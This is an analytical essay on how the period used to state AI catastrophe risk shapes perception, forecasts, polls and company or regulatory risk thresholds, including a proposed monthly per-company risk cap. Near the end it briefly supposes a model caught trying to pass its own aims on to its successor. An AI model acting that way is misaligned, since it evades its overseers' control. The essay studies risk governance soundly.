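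People may be right to expect an AI catastrophe late in the period, since the danger could rise as AI becomes more capable, as it does in Gan's model. But that would be a poor reason to wait, because an early pause does the most good in that model.

### Dates and durations

A period can be described by its end date ("by 2036") or by its length ("within ten years"). Read, Frederick and colleagues (2005), in *Four Score and Seven Years from Now*, offered students in London choices such as £370 in four months or £450 in 13 months. Students chose the larger, later sum 59% of the time when the options gave calendar dates, 27% when they gave delays in months, and 19% when they gave delays in weeks. In another experiment, in which two participants received real money, the figures were 65% for dates and 22% for delays. LeBoeuf (2006), in *Discount Rates for Time versus Dates*, found that people demand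 more money to wait when the wait is described by its length than when it is described by its end date.

One likely reason is that a date feels closer than the equivalent number of days. Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting*, showed people a date and a number of days and gave them six seconds to judge which period was shorter. Periods described by their end date felt about 17% shorter in the first experiment, with 140 people, and about 7% shorter in the second, with 80. Bröder and Krauß trust the smaller figure more because the second experiment tested a wider range of differences.

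If the 7% held for ten years, then at the start of 2027, "by the end of 2036" would feel about eight months nearer than "within ten years". However, the longest periods in these experiments were under a year, and people who have time to calculate may not make the error.

The choices in Read and colleagues' experiments also concerned money that people wanted to receive. Bröder and Krauß suggest that a stressful event may sound less threatening when described by a delay than by a date, but they did not test this. If they are right, Coxon's "by the end of the decade" would sound more pressing than a duration of the same length. Giving both the date and the duration might cancel the effect. Students in Read and colleagues' research who saw dates and delays together chose the later sum 21% of the time, close to the 19% with delays alone and well below the 40% with dates alone.

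### Whether people discount distant dangers

A danger "by 2100" may seem like a problem for other people, since many of today's adults will be dead by then. Anthropocene Magazine's *Climate scientists experiment with connecting people in the present* (2024) describes a study in which people divided resources among generations. They gave the most to the current generation and rapidly less to each later one. Those who gave more to future generations also expressed more support for climate policies that would require them to give something up now.

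Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) report that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, discount it much less than others do. Some of the people most worried about AI extinction are longtermists, so a distant date may reduce their concern less than it would the general public's.

It is less clear that making a danger seem nearer leads people to act. Syropoulos and colleagues note that this idea is common in discussions of climate change, but that a recent analysis suggests its importance "may be vastly overestimated".

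Rickard, Yang and Schuldt (2016), in *Here and now, there and then*, tested the effect of a nearer date using "departure dates", after which a city's climate will be unlike anything on record. They varied the city (New York or Singapore) and the date (2020, 2047 or 2066, according to the University of Maine's *Study examines how perceived closeness of climate change influences opinions*). The effect on support for climate policy depended on people's politics. The timing mattered for American conservatives, but an earlier date did not reliably persuade everyone.

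People's choices may also respond too little to how far off an outcome is. That fits the flood experiments, in which people reacted to many probabilities in much the same way whether the period was 10 years or 200. *Fragility of time* (Ebert and Prelec, 2007) argues that this response to time is easy to shift.

A departure date is when a change arrives, but a catastrophe "by 2100" could happen as soon as next year. People will treat the whole risk as distant only if they imagine the catastrophe near the end of the century. The late shift in the earthquake studies and the discounting of future generations could therefore reinforce each other.

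### One AI risk stated in three ways

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, starting in 2027, and never changes. The same risk can then be stated as 1% a year, 9.6% within ten years, or 52% by the end of 2100.

The 52% is the largest number, but readers may associate it with the 2090s. At a constant rate, the catastrophe has a 9.6% chance of coming in the first decade and about a 5% chance of coming in the last, because it may already have happened by then. A reader who thinks mainly of the 2090s reverses this pattern, as did the people who expected the aftershock risk to rise.

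| Prediction | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "9.6% within ten years" causes more concern than "1% a year" | Choices about flood insurance | Tested for floods, extrapolated to AI |
| "1% every year" feels nearer than "52% by 2100" | Daily and yearly wordings about disease | Extrapolated to much longer periods |
| Some readers expect the catastrophe late in the window | Volcano and earthquake forecasts | Tested for natural hazards, extrapolated to AI |
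| "By the end of 2036" feels nearer than "within ten years" | Choices about money and judgments of periods under a year | Extrapolated to danger and to longer periods |
| Readers treat "by 2100" as a problem for later generations | Division of resources among generations, climate messages | Mixed evidence, extrapolated to AI |

Of the three statements, the ten-year one probably causes the most concern among the general public. Its probability is large enough to notice, and the whole period falls within most readers' expected lifetimes. It is less certain that it causes more concern than the "by 2100" statement, because 52% may alarm readers enough to outweigh the later date. In the flood experiments, though, a 200-year figure did not clearly persuade more people than a five-year one.

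## How AI researchers, forecasters and the public answer over different periods

People in the experiments on floods and earthquakes reacted to a probability they were given, while people in many surveys about AI have to supply one themselves. Their answers should change with the period in the question, by an amount that depends on when they expect the danger to come.

### Checking answers against each other

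A catastrophe that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050, so the probability given for 2050 can't be lower than the one for 2030. The two answers also imply a risk for the years in between, and that risk has to be believable.

Suppose that at the start of 2027 someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% by the end of 2030 and 11% by the end of 2050. These answers imply a risk of about 2.6% a year for the first four years and, if no catastrophe has happened by then, less than 0.06% a year for the next twenty. Someone who expects the next few years to settle permanently whether AI is safe could defend these answers, but a person might also give them without believing this, because they barely noticed the dates.

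If people disagree about the yearly risk, their average cumulative risk grows more slowly than compounding the average yearly risk would suggest, just as it does for one person who is unsure of the rate. A group average that rises slowly is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, though one that hardly moves when the period doubles is stronger evidence.

### Forecasting the fall of Assad

US intelligence agencies sponsored a series of tournaments on forecasting world events. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2015) describes the winning strategy. Each year the researchers put the most accurate forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, together in elite teams. The superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions, although their accuracy might have been expected to decline if it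 had been due to luck.

The researchers also tested whether forecasters pay attention to the period in a question. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner give the example of Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria, which faced an armed rebellion in early 2012. Each forecaster estimated either the chance that the regime would fall within three months or the chance that it would fall within six.

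| Forecasters | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Implied chance in months 4–6, if the regime lasts that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forecasters | 40% | 41% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 11% |

The regular forecasters' answers are hard to believe because they imply that a regime with a 40% chance of falling in the first three months would have almost no chance of falling in the next three. At a constant rate, 40% over three months becomes 64% over six. The superforecasters' 15% would become 28%, close to the 24% they gave. Their slightly lower figure could be reasonable, since a government that has survived three months of fighting may well be sturdier than it looked.

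The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted that forecasters would neglect the time frame. He expected them to answer an easier question instead, whether the arguments for the regime's fall seemed stronger than the arguments against it. Mass defections from the army made its fall seem more likely and powerful allies made it seem less likely, but these considerations are the same whether the deadline is three months away or six.

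People may make the same substitution when answering questions about AI. Someone estimating the chance of extinction by 2036 might weigh the difficulty of alignment against the skill of the people working on it, then give the number they would also have given for 2050.

The Assad question is an extreme case. On the other questions Mellers and colleagues studied, regular forecasters did respond to such differences, but too little. Tetlock's accounts of the Assad question differ on the details. In a class for Edge (2015), he gave the two periods as six and twelve months.

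Superforecasters' accuracy over months doesn't establish that they would be equally accurate over decades. Mellers and colleagues attribute their accuracy to ability and thinking style, task-specific skills, motivation, and a stimulating environment. Forecasters can improve those skills when they soon learn whether they were right, but they can't yet get that feedback on forecasts for 2100.

*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) provides strong evidence that time preferences, such as wanting a reward sooner rather than later, distort real forecasts and that they reduced accuracy in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Long forecasts may suffer from this problem because a question such as "Will this happen by 2040?" can be settled early only if the event happens, which may give an impatient forecaster a reason to lean toward "yes".

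The researchers expect the distortion to grow as forecasts look further ahead, and to make forecasters overestimate many kinds of risk. They sampled mainly short-term forecasts, so the long-term effect is a prediction. Extinction is a special case because no forecaster could collect a reward for predicting it.

### AI researchers and the hundred-year limit

In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and varied the time frame of a question about extinction (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that ran similar surveys in 2016 and 2022.

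Each participant received one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The first question below has no time limit, and the second adds only the words "within the next 100 years".

| Question | People | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
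| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

The hundred-year limit lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points and left the median unchanged. Given the size of the groups and the wide spread of their answers, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about four points.

Taken literally, the two means imply a 14.4% risk in the first hundred years and only about 2% after that. The researchers may have thought that if AI ever destroys humanity, it will very likely do so within a century, which is a reasonable view for people who expect advanced AI fairly soon. Or they may have overlooked the hundred-year limit, as the regular forecasters seem to have done with Assad. A hundred years is too long a period to tell these explanations apart.

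Answers to the question about control are harder to defend. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one form of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than the broader event. Yet the mean estimate for it was about three percentage points higher and the median was twice as high, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Adding this cause to the question changed the answers more than limiting it to a century did.

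The format of the question also affected the answers. In another part of the survey, participants assumed that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad "in the long run". They gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, a mean of 9%. This was well below the mean of 16.2% for the first extinction question, which did not assume that such machines would exist, even though that assumption should raise the risk. Nearly everyone who answered the first question also answered this one.

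These researchers did take the period into account to some extent. Their median estimate of the chance of explosive technological progress was 20% within two years of such machines existing and 80% within thirty years. It is much easier to picture the difference between two years and thirty than the difference between a century and forever.

Who answers can matter far more than either kind of wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from Grace and colleagues. Neither question had an end date, but the audience's mean before the event was 50.5%, 34 points higher than the mean in Grace and colleagues' survey. People who attend a talk on AI risk are not a typical group, and the Harvard survey also added the word "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank space, and took place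 more than two years later.

Grace and colleagues' results show what researchers thought in 2023. Only 15% of the people they contacted took part, and AI has since done some things that participants expected to take decades. A ten-year estimate from that survey would need updating for both reasons.

### Asking for a date or for a probability

Any estimate of AI risk over a decade depends on when the person making it expects advanced AI to arrive. Grace and colleagues found that people's answers about when it will arrive depend heavily on how the question specifies time.

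Half the participants received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The other half received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave the number of years until each applied. Both groups were estimating the chance that a milestone would come by a certain date, but their answers differed. For machines that outperform people at every task, the group with fixed years put the chance at 50% after 34 years, while the group with fixed probabilities put it at 50% after 17 years.

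People who received fixed years also made later predictions in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. Their combined forecast put the 50% point at 2047.

The choice of format could almost double an estimate of catastrophe risk. For example, suppose advanced AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives. A 50% chance of arrival within 17 years then means a 33% chance within ten, while a 50% chance within 34 years means an 18% chance within ten. If arrival brought an immediate 10% risk of catastrophe in both cases, the ten-year risk would be 3.3% in the first and 1.8% in the second.

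Another pair of questions produced an even larger gap. One group of participants forecast when machines would outperform people at every task, and another group forecast when machines could fully take over every occupation. The 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the two achievements sound nearly the same.

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Implied yearly chance up to the first date | Implied yearly chance between the dates |
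|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 0.75% | 0.74% |

Each row is consistent by itself, with an almost constant yearly chance, but the rows are inconsistent with each other because the yearly chance is about four times as high for tasks as for occupations. Answers can therefore be consistent across dates and still depend on arbitrary choices of wording.

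The smooth rise within each row comes at least partly from the method. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, and a curve of that type can only rise with time. The questions on occupations came after several others about particular jobs, which may have led people to think of obstacles.

### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a better test because participants forecast the same catastrophe for 2030, 2050 and 2100. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results.

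A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives each group's median.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |

The next table shows these figures as average yearly risks, counted from the start of 2023 to the end of each year given.

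| Forecast | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.00125% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI catastrophe, experts | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.063% | 0.067% | 0.045% |

The superforecasters' implied yearly risk from AI is nearly thirty times as high in 2031–2050 as in the years before, while their implied yearly risk from nuclear weapons hardly changes. This difference is what one would expect if they thought about timing, since nuclear weapons already existed when they made their forecasts and the most dangerous AI systems did not. If they had applied the same rule of thumb to every question, the two risks would have followed similar patterns.

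Natural disasters offer a rough check, because the danger from asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions should hardly change within a century. The superforecasters put the probability of a natural catastrophe at 0.0026% by 2030, 0.015% by 2050 and 0.05% by 2100. These forecasts imply that the yearly risk doubles after 2030, for no obvious physical reason. An error of that size is much too small to explain a thirtyfold rise for AI.

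After 2050, the implied yearly risk from AI falls by about a fifth for superforecasters and by over a third for experts. They may have thought that a world that reached 2050 safely would probably have learned to control AI. They may also have added too little for the extra fifty years. The nuclear figure also falls by a third, which is some evidence for the second explanation. However, uncertainty about the true level of danger would also make the average risk decline over time.

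These yearly figures are calculated from medians, so they may not match any individual's beliefs, because the person with the median forecast for 2030 may not be the person with the median forecast for 2050. Comparing each person's forecasts for different years would allow a much stricter test.

The forecasts also show that converting a long-term figure to a shorter period at a constant rate can misrepresent what forecasters expect in the near term. The superforecasters' 2.13% by 2100 is equivalent to about 0.028% a year, or 0.22% by 2030, which is 22 times their own forecast for 2030. For the experts, the same conversion gives 1.3%, almost four times their forecast.

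The gap between the groups also depends on the date. The experts' figure is 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but less than six times for 2100. In percentage points, the gap grows from about a third of a point to nearly ten. A journalist could truthfully report that the gap narrows over longer periods, using the ratio, or that it widens, using percentage points.

The tournament's forecasts for extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, were lower still. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.0001%, or one in a million, by 2030, while experts put it at 3% by 2100. When superforecasters assumed that AI with broadly human-level or transformative abilities would arrive by 2070, their estimate of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled. Part of their low estimate therefore came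 from doubt that such AI would arrive in time, rather than from confidence that it would be safe.

The tournament ended before ChatGPT was released, so its low figures for 2030 reflect expectations from a very different period in AI. They are better evidence of how careful forecasters' estimates change with the date than of how dangerous AI is today.

### A survey of risks up to 2030

More recent estimates for a short period are far higher, but they concern a much broader class of events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts that researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland led in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views between rounds. The participants included staff from the UK and Korean AI safety institutes, university researchers, and people who manage AI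 risk at banks and other large companies, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would lead to catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. If current trends continued, they put the chance above 10% for 18 of them. With cost-effective precautions, it was still above 10% for five, according to MIT Sloan's summary.

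A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year at a constant rate, nearly fifty times the yearly risk implied by the tournament experts' forecast for 2030. But a catastrophe in the tournament meant more than 800 million deaths, while the MIT and Queensland researchers counted as a catastrophe anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify if the losses were large enough.

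The one-in-five chance that Axios reported comes from this survey, but the article's opening leaves out the financial route to catastrophe. That figure and Hubinger's figure for extinction cover different events as well as different periods.

The overall chance of a catastrophe by 2030 also can't be calculated from the separate figures for the 18 risks. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If a single event would trigger all of them, it would be 10%. The total implied by the experts' answers is somewhere in between because the categories overlap, and one disaster could involve weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities.

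### Public polls with and without a period

Prominent polls on AI and human survival tend not to specify a time frame. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The question, which Roser (2026) quotes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, gives no date beyond the word "future".

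Earlier that month, the polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The article describes this as the risk of AI "eventually" destroying humanity, which doesn't specify a period.

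Polls that do state a period mostly ask about something milder.

| Poll | Subject | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Threat to human survival | None | 73% at least somewhat concerned |
| Public First | Destruction of humanity | "Eventually" | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
| Pew | Effect on society | Next 20 years | 40% negative, 16% positive |
| Gallup and Bentley University | Number of US jobs | Next decade | Nearly 80% expect a reduction |

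The Pew figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively poll finds* reported those on jobs. The questions covered different harms, and "negative" does not mean the same as "concerned", so the table does not show that people worry less about AI over twenty years than over an unlimited period.

Even two polls by the same organization can be hard to compare. In February 2026, Pew asked about AI's effects on society over twenty years. 40% of respondents expected negative effects, 16% expected positive effects, 31% expected equally positive and negative effects, and 13% were unsure. In June, Pew asked how people felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, without specifying a period. 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. Answers to the twenty-year question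 were less negative, but that question was about effects on society, while the June question was about feelings.

Roser compared five surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos and found more negative than positive views in every one. The gap varied with the wording, and a smaller share of people reported a positive view when they were offered a middle answer. Public opinion therefore does seem to lean negative, but a difference of ten or twenty points between polls could easily come from something other than the period they asked about.

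Roser compared only surveys that recruited people at random. He excluded polls of volunteers who sign up online because these can be very inaccurate about unusual beliefs. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. Public First surveyed people online, so if its participants had signed themselves up, its finding that 17% thought destruction almost certain should be treated with some caution.

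Concern is also a poor measure of probability. Someone who sees a 1% chance of extinction may be very concerned because extinction would be so terrible, while someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction a century from now may not be. Roser reasonably takes the Quinnipiac result to mean that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk, but the result doesn't show how large they think the risk is or when they expect it. Grace and colleagues noted a similar ambiguity in researchers' answers about which scenarios deserved concern over the next thirty years. A scenario could worry researchers because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

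People's answers about what to do also don't show when they expect a catastrophe. In the Public First survey, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Some of those who wanted a pause may have feared a catastrophe within a few years, as Coxon did, while others may have wanted to protect their grandchildren. These two groups might disagree sharply about how long the pause should last.

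### Testing the effect of the period directly

Grace and colleagues randomly varied the time frame of a question about AI extinction, but used only two versions, a century and no time limit. Their result is little evidence of how people would answer for the periods that matter most in public debate, such as the next five or ten years. A fuller experiment would change only the period in the question.

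Researchers could randomly assign each person to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction within one, ten or thirty years, by 2100, or ever. Everyone would get the same definition of extinction and the same blank space for a number. If people ignore the period, the average answers will be about the same for every period. If they assume a constant risk of 1% a year, the answers should be near 1% for one year, 10% for ten and 26% for thirty.

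Few people think the danger from AI is constant over time, so the researchers would also need to find out when participants expect very powerful AI to arrive. Someone who expects it in 2040 can sensibly give almost the same tiny probability for the next year as for the next ten. Without knowing this expectation, the researchers could wrongly conclude that the person had ignored the period.

After giving a first answer, each person could estimate the risk for a second period, which would let the researchers check individuals as well as averages. Many people would probably do better on the second question, because seeing two periods draws attention to the difference between them. The first answer better indicates how people respond to an ordinary poll, which usually names one period at most.

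The response format also needs testing. Grace and colleagues cite research in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. Participants gave much lower estimates when they saw examples of other low-probability events. Researchers could therefore show such examples to half the participants, to test whether people distinguish between the risk over one year and over ten only when they have a feel for very small probabilities.

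If answers varied as widely as they did among Grace and colleagues' participants, the experiment would need about 330 people per period to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two periods. It would need about 2,100 per period to have the same chance of detecting a two-point difference, which is close to the one the hundred-year limit produced.

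## Which unit of time a safety target should use

Whoever sets a safety target can choose the period it uses, whereas people answering survey questions about AI risk have to accept the period in the question. The choice affects how much total danger the target permits and how easily a company could technically meet it while the danger grew.

### Units in other industries

Engineers usually measure risk per unit of exposure. Passengers are in danger while an aircraft is flying, so the US limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per flight-hour. If the limit were per aircraft per year, a plane that flew 400 hours a year could be ten times as dangerous per hour as one that flew 4,000.

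A nuclear reactor contains dangerous material all year round, so regulators set risk limits per reactor-year. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that US operators must keep the risk of damage to the reactor core below one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the risk of a large radioactive release below one in a million.

Some safety equipment, such as an emergency generator, is needed only when something else fails, so engineers want to know how often it fails to start on demand. If a generator fails once in 1,000 starts, a hospital with two power cuts a year has about a 0.2% yearly chance of losing power completely. A hospital with an equally reliable generator but twenty power cuts a year has about a 2% chance.

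Many AI safeguards resemble the generator. The percentage of attempts that a filter stops means little without the number of attempts. If a filter stops 99% of attempts to get instructions for a weapon, about ten in a thousand attempts will succeed.

A limit per unit also doesn't cap the number of units. Suppose that 400 reactors, roughly the number operating worldwide, all run at the US limit for core damage. The chance of at least one damaged core is then about 4% a year and 63% over 25 years. Building another 400 would nearly double the yearly chance, even if every reactor met the limit. These totals are the highest possible for reactors that meet the limit, and many reactors may be much safer. Core damage also doesn't always harm the public. If the same 400 reactors ran at the limit for large releases, the chance of at least one large release would be 0.04% a year.

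After an accident at one reactor, engineers can make the others safer. Human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI would leave no such opportunity, so a small risk per unit of time is reassuring only if the total risk is also small.

### AI companies' thresholds

In the four industries that Behrens and Özcan studied (nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation), government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk, and companies must show that they meet it. AI companies mostly write their own rules, and the capability thresholds they rely on don't include a probability.

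Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One group of criteria concerned risk tolerance, the most risk that a company will accept. Meta scored highest on defining it, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. The other nine companies scored below 10%.

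Some companies described the harm they wanted to prevent without stating how likely it would have to be before they stopped. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's definition for misuse was more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Under either definition, a company could accept a yearly chance of one in a million or one in ten.

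One of OpenAI's capability thresholds does mention time. AI systems would cross it by producing a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. But the threshold measures how fast AI is improving and doesn't limit how much danger the company may create in those months.

The scores reflect what companies have published, so a company might have a private limit that earned it no credit. The scoring also involved judgment, and SaferAI, which carried out the assessment, had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its policy. Stelling and colleagues' main finding was that none of the policies expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. That finding is less open to dispute, because anyone can check whether a policy contains a probability.

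Companies can't easily borrow a limit from existing AI standards either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that most of those standards were written for narrow systems, before general-purpose AI existed.

### Arguments for and against risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle because they concern harm itself. A model's ability to help design a toxin is only a rough guide to danger, which also depends on who can use the model and how well society can defend itself. Risk thresholds also let a company measure different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Otherwise, the company might unknowingly accept far more risk from hacking than from biological weapons.

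A limit set beforehand also makes it harder for a company to see a worrying estimate and then decide it is acceptable. A regulator can set the limit and leave engineers to work out how to meet it, which is useful when today's best safeguards may soon be out of date.

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. There have been few accidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know most about their models, and governments, which know most about terrorists and other attackers.

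A firm limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors, or asking different people to estimate different steps. For a biological attack, one person might estimate the chance that an attacker devises a workable plan, another the chance that the attacker acquires the material, and so on for five steps. Dividing the steps makes it harder for one person to manipulate the result, but small errors can multiply. If all five estimates are a third too low, the combined estimate will be about an eighth of the true risk.

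It is also hard to decide which harms to count for general-purpose AI, because a developer can't foresee everything people will do with a model. Somebody must also decide how much risk is acceptable, which involves judgments about the value of human lives and future generations. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make that decision implicitly whenever they release a system.

Other industries offer little help in deciding how low the target probability should be. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some rules, if applied to extinction, would also set limits that no company could ever show it met. The Dutch nuclear limit, for example, is one in 100,000 a year for ten deaths and becomes a hundred times stricter with each tenfold increase in deaths,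 so for eight billion deaths it would be about one in 64 billion trillion a year.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies because it matches the business year. But they note that terrorists might need several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help, so a limit on harm within twelve months would not cover such an attack.

A risk limit involves two periods, the one in which the company acts and the one in which the harm occurs. If a yearly limit counts only harm that occurs within the year, a company can meet it merely because the harm it causes comes later. The limit could instead cover all harm that results from one year's activity, whenever it occurs, though this would be harder to estimate.

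### What experts thought of thresholds

Many experts share both the interest in risk thresholds and the doubts about them. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 people from government, business, universities and civil society in autumn 2024. Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
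|---|---|
| If a system exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before release | 1.49 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| A lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes thresholds hard to set and check | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Different types of harm should have different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
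| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |

The average response was exactly zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release. Participants wanted companies to take risk estimates seriously but did not, on the whole, want them to decide releases by a number alone. Koessler and colleagues give similar advice, though the two works are not fully independent because Jonas Schuett co-wrote both.

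Participants supported checking systems against thresholds before release (1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and whenever a company releases a new version (1.30). None of the statements was about the period over which harm should be measured for a risk threshold. A regulator could check a yearly limit every month, or a monthly limit once a year, so these answers don't settle which unit to use. The questionnaire was also worded as if thresholds were worth having, which may have raised support for them.

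### A cap of 1% per company per month

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, includes a cap on existential risk with an explicit unit, the company-month. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give each an employee's access to the AI companies. They would estimate the existential risk that a company would create over a given future period. If the weighted average of their estimates was too high, the company would have to make its plans safer.

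The figure of 1% comes from the example behind Gan's model, in which the transition to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of losing control. The AI Futures Project supposes that risk limits could reduce that risk to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, that averages roughly 1% per company per month.

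A company that creates a 1% risk in each of 18 months has a total risk of 1 − 0.99^18, or about 17%. Three such companies have 54 company-months between them, and if their risks are independent, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. Shared causes would make the combined risk lower.

The calculation fits a transition of 18 months, but the proposal is meant to slow AI development. The same cap permits more total risk over a longer transition.

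| Length of the transition | One company | Three companies | Six companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 17% | 42% | 66% |
| 30 months | 26% | 60% | 84% |
| 69 months | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Thirty months allows for the year or so of extra time that the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could take without an international agreement. Over that period, three companies would each have to average a risk of about 0.57% a month to keep the total at 40%. The 69 months come from Gan's model of racing companies, in which a common limit on research effort would stretch the transition to that length. The total risk there is only 4.1%, because the extra time allows much more safety research. The table therefore shows the risk that a 1% cap would permit, which may be far more than the companies would take.

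The AI Futures Project adds that 1% is an average, and that it would set the monthly maximum higher because the early months would probably be less dangerous than the later ones. But a higher maximum alone wouldn't keep the average at 1%. If the maximum were 3% and all three companies reached it every month, the risk over 18 months would be 81%. Keeping the total near 40% would also require a limit on the sum of the companies' monthly risks.

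The 40% is also not a level of danger that anyone considers acceptable. The AI Futures Project suggests setting the target at what the United States could achieve by itself, then tightening it if China adopts similar rules. Regulators in older industries usually start from how much harm the public should have to bear. A target based on what is achievable in a race could permit almost any risk if the race were intense enough.

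The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the cap is "enormously high" and contrasts its one chance in 100 with aviation's one in a billion. The numbers differ by a factor of ten million, but the cap is per month and the aviation limit is per hour. Spread evenly over a month, the 1% cap allows an hourly risk about 14,000 times the aviation limit. That is still alarming, especially since an aviation failure destroys an aircraft, while an AI failure could end human control of the future.

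### Why cap risk instead of computing power

The AI Futures Project considers three simpler rules. The government could temporarily stop companies from improving their most capable models. It could require them to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. Or it could allow them to use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.

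An auditor could check any of these more easily than an estimate of existential risk. They are also harder to abuse. A limit on computing power applies equally to every company. With a risk estimate, a government that disliked one company could pressure the assessors, and their bias would be hard to prove.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless thinks that a well-run cap on risk would work best, because a company could comply by making its systems safer as well as by slowing down. It might choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow, or spend more on monitoring. The company would also have a strong reason to withdraw a model caught trying to pass its own aims on to its successor, which a limit on computing power would not provide. Fixed limits on computing power also add most of their extra time early in the transition, when time is less valuable than it is later.

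The cap has weaknesses even if the assessors are honest. It rewards companies for reducing near-term risk, so they may neglect research that will matter only years later. It also requires assessors who can produce quantitative risk estimates. The evaluation organization METR has reviewed risks at several companies, but its report contained none. For these reasons, the AI Futures Project would begin with the simpler rules and introduce the cap after more preparation.

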